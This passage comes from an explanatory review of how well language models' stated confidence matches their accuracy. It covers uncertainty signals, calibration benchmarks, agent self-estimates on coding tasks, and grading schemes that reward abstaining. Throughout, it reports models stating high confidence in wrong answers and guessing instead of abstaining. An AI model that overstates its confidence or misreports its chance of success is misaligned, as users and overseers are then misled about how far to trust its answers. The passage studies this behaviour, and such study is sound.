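Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the questions and models differ. Voss tested several signals on TableBench, a set of 836 questions about tables, and included two closed models. He also proposed his own signal, which measures how often answers agree when a model gets the same table in four file formats. The table gives AUROC.

| Signal | Calls per question | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
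|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.697 | 0.756 | 0.747 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.624 | 0.423 | 0.699 |
| Agreement across formats | 4 | 0.776 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| Voting | 5 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.828 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 0.829 |

Signals from repeated answers did better than self-assessment for all three models, and Gemini's P(True) was worse than chance. Voting and semantic entropy were almost identical because Voss grouped answers by their text after tidying up the format, which is enough for short answers from a table. The comparison isn't perfectly even for Llama, because voting also changed the answers and raised accuracy from 33.0% for single answers to 42.5%, so the signals were tested on different sets of answers. On an easier set of table questions, however, Gemini's stated confidence (0.812) did better than agreement across formats (0.776).

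The models in Voss's study date from 2024 and 2025, and he did not test probes. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared probes with other signals on 1,000 trivia questions, but only for the small model Gemma 3 4B. Its stated confidence was close to its maximum on 97.7% of questions and had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of the answer's first token scored 0.701. Six probes at different layers and tokens ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, and the best was in the middle layer at the end of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that in the larger Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence (0.74) nearly matched token probability (0.76) on trivia and was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 against 0.20. The two studies worded their requests differently, so size may not be the only reason for the improvement.

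What a user can measure also depends on what the provider makes available.

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per answer | Use on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | Only if the provider returns them |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or repeated true/false replies | One short call, or several | Yes |
| P(IK) | Fine-tuning and questions with known answers | One pass over the question | Rarely |
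| Voting and SelfCheckGPT | Text only | Several more answers | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and a model that compares meanings | Several more answers, plus the comparisons | Yes, by counting samples |
| Probe | Activations and labelled answers | Almost none after training | No |

GPT-4 did not return token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time they published. For open models, semantic entropy probes can avoid repeated sampling. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes these probes, which Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained to estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single pass. Sampling usually multiplies the compute by five to ten, and the probes need only a fraction of that. Cho and colleagues point out that the probes share the main limitation of semantic entropy. They predict whether the samples would disagree,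 so a mistake that the model always repeats still looks certain.

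## How well stated confidence matches actual success

Most calibration tests of frontier models use stated confidence because any model can provide it. In some tests, the model states how likely its answer to a single question is to be right. In others, the model works as an agent, completing a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, and states how likely it is to succeed.

### Multiple-choice questions

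ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, has 200 four-option questions about the movement of objects in a physical scene, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts that should be unavailable to a model, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each model three times. They asked for a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and explained in the prompt that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess. They scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have favoured models that refuse the hardest questions.

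| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
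| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of the 15 models, well above the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The best realistic score is about 0.047 rather than 0, because a quarter of the questions are meant to be pure guesses. A model would get that score by answering all the other questions perfectly and stating 25% on the guesses.

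The researchers claim that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and ECE supports this slightly better than the tied Brier scores do. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a higher ECE than GPT-5 at standard effort, though the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. A version of ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bins shows a clearer gap, with 0.115 for Gemini and 0.059 for Opus 4.6. Accuracy and calibration differ more clearly lower in the table, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about as many questions right as the human tester but had a Brier score of 0.183, compared with the human's 0.105.

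The human tester was a single volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general. The volunteer got 28% of the unknowable questions right, close to chance. The stronger models' stated confidence on these questions tended to be 25%, but they were right far more often than that. This suggests that the right option was sometimes easy to guess, which may explain some of the models' apparent underconfidence.

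### Humanity's Last Exam

Calibration looks much worse on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, uses 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. It reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error in percentage points, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

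$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four OpenAI reasoning models in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* They also replaced each model's confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100 and recalculated the error.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
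|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

The first three models would have been better calibrated if they had stated random numbers as their confidence. o3 had a much lower error, but it was still hardly better than random. Its confidence was spread almost evenly from 0 to 100 and had no clear relation to its accuracy.

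Accuracy has since risen a great deal. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4% and an error of 46. By November 2026, the top model on the leaderboard had reached an accuracy of 54.8% with an error of 39, and the runner-up had 46.5% with an error of 20. Among all 55 entries, only the runner-up had a lower reported error than o3's 34.

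An overconfident model can lower its RMS error by getting more answers right, without becoming more cautious. The error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the leading model's average confidence was at most about 94%. It could have been as confident as o1 and still have halved the error through better accuracy. The runner-up's average confidence was at most about 67%, so it must have stated lower confidence than o1. These limits are approximate because the published errors seem slightly too low. For example, o1's error of 83 is smaller than the 85-point gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, which would be impossible in a complete calculation.

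### Why a test of failures exaggerates overconfidence

The way Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions also raises the measured error. A question with an exact answer could enter the test only if several frontier models of the time got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question could enter only if those models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter and went on to human reviewers.

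Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 of them wrong. A test that kept only those 200 would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is weaker but still present for a model that played no part in the filtering, because different models get many of the same questions wrong. Part of the fall in calibration error since o1 may therefore come from newer models making different mistakes from the ones the test collected.

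Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, since they cause confident right answers to be marked wrong. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The test's organisers partly replicated this finding.

Selection doesn't fully excuse o1's confidence of 93%, though. The questions are visibly specialised, and a well-calibrated model would lower its confidence on the kind of question it often gets wrong. o1 apparently lowered its confidence very little. On GSM8K, a set of simple school maths problems, Han and colleagues found that its average confidence was 100% and its accuracy 96.4%. Its calibration error was 4 on GSM8K and 83 on Humanity's Last Exam, although its confidence was nearly the same on both.

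Newer models' calibration also varies widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on ConfidenceBench, but its calibration error of 46 on Humanity's Last Exam almost certainly reflects overconfidence. A calibration score on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a model's confidence on others.

### Answers from a folder of documents

In the tests described so far, models answer from memory or calculation. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) instead had agents search a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. Each of six models attempted all 41 questions three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder. With each answer, the agent had to give its confidence from 0 to 100 and list the files it had relied on. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, whose confidence varied least,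 with Claude Fable 5, whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. The ECE values are calculated from the paper's four confidence groups (0–59, 60–79, 80–89 and 90–100).

| Model and documents | Answers at 90% or above | Average confidence of these | Share of these that were right | ECE, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% | 0.16 |
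| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5, whole folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 0.10 |

Fable's confidence was useful for deciding which answers to check. With the whole folder, it was right on 89% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence and on 62% of the rest. Sol's confidence was usually high even when it had an obvious reason to doubt its answer. On about 25 of its 123 attempts with the whole folder, Sol used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had found. It was right on only 44% of these attempts. Only five of its 123 answers had a confidence below 90%, so at least 20 of the answers it gave after running out of searches had 90% or more.

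Fable's better calibration comes partly from its usual level of confidence. On an easier chart-reading quiz, both models were right 97.1% of the time. Sol's average confidence of 97.9% nearly matched that accuracy, while Fable's 89.3% was too low. Each model's average confidence changed by at most a few points between the quiz and the document search, so the difficulty of the test largely determined which model looked better calibrated.

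Sánchez also found that his grading program had rejected some correct answers, for example "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, when the six models had the whole folder, 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more. A provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. The overconfidence figures in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high. In addition, 41 questions are too few to rank the six models reliably.

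### Forecasts of scientific advances

A forecaster can't look up the answer. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, wrote questions based on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which of four technical approaches would achieve it, and when it would appear. The main results cover events after each model's training data ended.

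GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 70%, and both were well calibrated on these questions, with ECEs of 0.033 and 0.022. The other four models had ECEs of at least 0.2. When the question was whether an advance would happen at all, every model's accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance, and ECEs ranged from 0.16 to 0.31. A forecaster who can't tell whether something will happen should say 50%, but the models stated higher confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were therefore well calibrated on one type of forecast but not the other, even though both types concerned the same scientific advances.

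The yes-or-no questions may be nearly impossible to answer, because the researchers made false versions by altering details of real findings. To check this, they gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. The people were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%, which suggests that the evidence contained useful clues. But some participants may have partly remembered the events, and GPT-4o is much older than current frontier models.

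The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues call this a systematic bias, but their selection of events may have caused some of it. Every date question concerns an advance that had already appeared by March 2026. Even a forecaster whose dates were sensible overall would tend to predict too late on these questions, because they exclude advances that had not happened by then, including any it had expected too early.

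### Predicting success before starting

For a long task, a model's estimate of its chance of success is most useful before the work begins, when the user can still choose another model or do the job by hand. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested such estimates in models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They showed each model 1,140 short Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The model then attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model might otherwise have solved the task before estimating.

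Every model overestimated its success rate, although the prompt had warned that a failure after a prediction of success would be "a very costly mistake". Most models still tended to give higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the two kinds of task apart. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, but several of their models had a higher AUROC than most Claude models.

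### Decisions when failure is costly

The second experiment tested how these estimates affect decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. After each accepted contract, they told the model whether its program had worked, and all earlier contracts stayed in its context.

Half of the contracts were tasks that the model could solve. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

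$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

A model that accepts every contract has $a = b = 1$ and earns nothing on average. One that accepts 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per contract, and one that accepts all the solvable contracts and no others earns 50 cents. An overconfident model can therefore rank the contracts well but still earn little, because it puts nearly all of them above its threshold for accepting.

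Some models accepted fewer contracts as they gained experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. AUROC rose only slightly, even in the models that improved. They earned more mainly because they became more selective, which made better use of their existing ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. No model became fully calibrated, and the average estimates stayed above 50% throughout.

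The decisions mostly followed from the estimates. For someone who only wants to maximise expected profit, a contract is worth accepting when the chance of success is above 50%. The models behaved as if they had a higher threshold, which indicates aversion to risk. Barkan and colleagues measured this aversion by assuming that, at the threshold $p_T$, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

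$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1 - p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Here $w$ is the profit so far and $u$ is the value that the model's choices imply for each level of profit. A threshold of 0.7, for example, would mean that losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models make approximately rational decisions from estimates that are too high. The reply format weakens the evidence for rationality, because the model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same line and could make the decision fit the number it had just written. Yamin and colleagues, who asked for the two in separate conversations, found a weaker connection between them. Barkan and colleagues also told the models in the prompt to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence, so their experiment doesn't show how much the models would learn from failures without that hint.

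### Estimates during and after the work

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. The agent estimated its chance of success after each of up to 70 tool calls, and once more after submitting its work.

As the agents learned more about each task, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve. In four of the ten models, the final estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the first. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which gradually closed the gap between the two.

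*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent saw either the task and the project's code before work began, the unfinished work, or the finished code change. In a fourth condition, it was prompted to look for bugs in the finished change before estimating. Overconfidence in the table is the average estimate minus the actual success rate.

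| Model (success rate) | Estimate | Overconfidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 35 points | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After the work | 39 points | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After a search for bugs | 26 points | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 77 points | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After the work | 55 points | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
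| | After a search for bugs | 40 points | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 37 points | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After the work | 34 points | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After a search for bugs | 20 points | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All the Brier scores are worse than those from always stating each model's true success rate, which would be 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. But with only 100 tasks, the differences between before and after could be due to chance.

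Stated confidence fell sharply during the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, then rose to 61% for the finished work. The drop was not a useful warning of failure, because it was larger on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points).

These falling estimates seem to conflict with the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude Sonnet models. The studies used different tasks and models, and they also differed in who estimated the chance of success. Barkan and colleagues had agents rate their own work as they went along, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to judge an unfinished attempt, which may have looked unlikely to succeed because it was incomplete. Neither study varied who made the estimate while keeping the tasks and model the same, so this explanation remains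 untested.

### Whether reasoning improves calibration

The main evidence that reasoning helps comes from ConfidenceBench, which compares GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score fell from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then rose to 0.121 at high effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that more reasoning generally improves calibration, but their ECE values of 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076 give little support for this because they differ by less than the variation between runs. The improvement in Brier score may come from slightly higher accuracy or better discrimination.

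On long tasks, reasoning models were no better than other models, and sometimes worse, in both overconfidence and discrimination, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better. Most of that comparison is between different models, but they also made a closer comparison by running GPT-5.1 with reasoning off and at medium effort. Its final estimates discriminated significantly better than its first ones with reasoning off, but not at medium effort.

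Results for the OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam also show that reasoning is not enough for good calibration. All four models write out a chain of thought, yet their calibration errors ranged from 34 to 83. A chain of thought that works towards an answer can make it look better supported without testing it. None of these studies separated reasoning about the problem from reasoning about the chance of being wrong. The evidence is compatible with a small benefit on single questions when reasoning effort rises from a low level. It shows no benefit on long tasks, although those tests used models from 2025 or earlier.

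### How the request changes the estimate

Small changes to a prompt can affect calibration more than reasoning effort does. On the easy problems of GSM8K, o3 was underconfident: its confidence averaged 84%, but it answered 96.7% of the problems correctly. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence score, its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. o3 didn't write the explanations, so they can't have caused the improvement. The same request had no effect on the calibration error of o1, o3-mini or o4-mini.

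In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, prompting models to look for bugs had a larger and more consistent effect, lowering overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in all three models compared with an ordinary review. But a prompt that makes an overconfident model more pessimistic about every task will improve its calibration, even if it doesn't help the model tell successes from failures. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that the two models found real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant.

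This kind of uniform shift doesn't require a second review. Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates, to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. The rescaled estimates distinguished good work from bad no better than the original ones did.

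Overconfidence can also depend on whether the model is asked for its confidence before or after answering. The experiments on activations gave some reason to ask afterwards, when the model has an answer to evaluate. But Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Cash and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the order made little difference to the overconfidence of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro was far more overconfident beforehand, when its average estimate was 99%. Kaddour and colleagues propose asking for confidence before the work, to decide which tasks to hand over, and for a search for bugs afterwards, to decide which results to accept. They have not yet tested this combination.

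## Deciding when to say "I don't know"

A model that can estimate its chance of being right still has to decide whether to answer, and that decision also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. If a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%. The same model could therefore reasonably guess what an acronym stands for but refuse to guess how many people a lift can carry.

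A bad confidence estimate leads to bad decisions about when to answer, even when the penalty for a wrong answer is clear. With a confidence threshold of 75%, o1 would have answered most of Humanity's Last Exam because it was overconfident, though it got only 8% of the questions right.

### Why pre-training leaves some errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. They attribute such errors to what pre-training optimises and how developers grade the finished models.

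The first part of the argument assumes ideal training text that contains no false statements. It starts from a sorting task in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can sort them by labelling a statement true if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is tied to how badly it sorts:

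$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid responses. For a birthday there are two, the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so the fraction is about 0.005. If a person's birthday wasn't in the training data, the model can separate the right date from the wrong ones no better than chance. Its sorting error is then 0.5, and if $\delta$ is small, nearly every date it gives for that person is wrong.

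The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff with how often those statements occur in the training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large, because the text usually gives an answer. Pre-training tends to shrink $\delta$, and so makes this behavior less likely, because whenever $\delta$ is not zero, the model could predict the text better by scaling the probabilities of the statements above the cutoff up or down.

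The expected number of errors depends on how often the training text repeats each fact. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since the text mentions them many times. But if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses an estimate, going back to Alan Turing, that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. The proof also subtracts a correction of $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples, which is 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion, so the 20% figure is a good approximation only for very large datasets.

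Language models also make errors that missing facts don't explain. They have often invented references, even though publications are usually mentioned several times in their training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models can also miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

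### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and many methods do reduce hallucination, but ordinary grading works against them by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a random date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. The calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that got every question wrong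 and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

To illustrate the problem, the researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, cite OpenAI's own results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The net score in the last column is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer | Net score |
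|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer.

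### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to each question and scoring the reply as follows:

$$\text{right: } +1 \qquad \text{"I don't know": } 0 \qquad \text{wrong: } -\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under ordinary grading, a guess earns 0.6 on average and abstaining earns 0. Under the rule, a guess earns

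$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

so the model should abstain. At $t = 0$ the penalty disappears and the rule becomes ordinary grading.

The 2026 paper mostly uses an equivalent version that gives $t$ points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model in the example would then get 0.75 for abstaining and an expected 0.6 for answering. Penalties for errors are an old idea, familiar from school exams, but most earlier benchmarks that used them did not tell the model. With a hidden penalty, no single model can be best in general, because the threshold determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. If the question states the threshold, the same model can take it into account when deciding whether to guess.

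To see whether this would change what developers prefer, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell shows the score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, told that errors cost as much as right answers earn |
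|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for every model when the prompt stated no rule, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, it raised every score. But the gains in the "told to guess" column come from a different procedure, because a model that can't abstain has to pick the better of its two answers. The second column also shows that the safeguard helps even when the model doesn't know about the penalty. So most of the incentive to use the safeguard comes from penalising errors at all, and stating the penalty adds a smaller improvement.

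### Objections and replies

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the research, disputes several writers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that a model can always abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The theorem about pre-training, which might seem to support those writers, allows for this system because the system doesn't reproduce the patterns of its training text. In practice, though, a general assistant has to recognise which of its answers are unreliable. If it answers whenever its confidence is above 90%, it will still give a wrong answer that it believes with 99% confidence.

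OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. This responds to another objection, that better models with web search will answer nearly every question correctly and rarely need to abstain. Ordinary grading also still rewards a guess whenever a search fails.

Real users almost never state a threshold, so a model could learn to be careful when a test announces a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are more realistic. They still prefer to state it because the right penalty varies with the question and the user, and developers would struggle to agree on an unstated one. They also accept that "right, wrong or abstain" is a crude set of categories, which leaves out hedges such as "I would guess" and the difference between a small error and a dangerous one.

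The claim that grading makes hallucination persist is the least tested. The experiment with the safeguard shows which scores would favour an existing technique, but it didn't include training a model under the new scores to see whether it hallucinated less. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers don't always choose the model with the higher accuracy.

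### Two ways to score well on AA-Omniscience

Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from a company that compares AI models, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. It reports three numbers. If $c$ is the share of questions that the model answers correctly and $w$ the share it answers wrongly, then

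$$\text{accuracy} = c \qquad \text{net score} = 100\,(c - w) \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{1-c}$$

The net score is the same as Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 50% threshold, except that the prompt doesn't have to state it. They note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same score.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, so it differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly and got the other 5% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that got 10% right and 9% wrong and declined the rest would have a rate of 10%, although almost half of its attempts were wrong.

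In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of only 46. The net score is the share of correct answers, $c$, minus the share of wrong answers, $w$, so for Fable, $w = 0.68 - 0.46 = 0.22$. The published summary gives Carbon's hallucination rate, $w/(1-c)$, as 11%. Substituting $w = 0.11(1-c)$ into $c - w = 0.54$ gives $c = 0.65/1.11 \approx 0.59$ for Carbon.

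| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% (arithmetic) |
| Wrong | about 22% (arithmetic) | about 5% (arithmetic) |
| Partial answer or abstention | about 10% (arithmetic) | about 37% (arithmetic) |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% (arithmetic) | 11% |

Fable scores well because it gets more questions right, and Carbon because it seldom answers wrongly. Fable was wrong on only 22% of all questions, despite its hallucination rate of 69%. Which model is preferable depends on the penalty for errors. With these answers, Fable would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the reward for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35%. At a threshold of 75%, where each error loses 3 points, Fable's score would fall to about 2 and Carbon's to about 45. This assumes that neither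 model would change its behaviour if the prompt announced the penalty.

Extreme caution can also mean fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. Fable took third place with 46, so Argon can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

The November 2026 scores are not directly comparable with those from the launch a year earlier, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score only slightly above 0, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The change of questions can't explain the rise to 54, because it made the test harder. There is also no sign that developers had trained on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Across 86 models, net scores on the public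 and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

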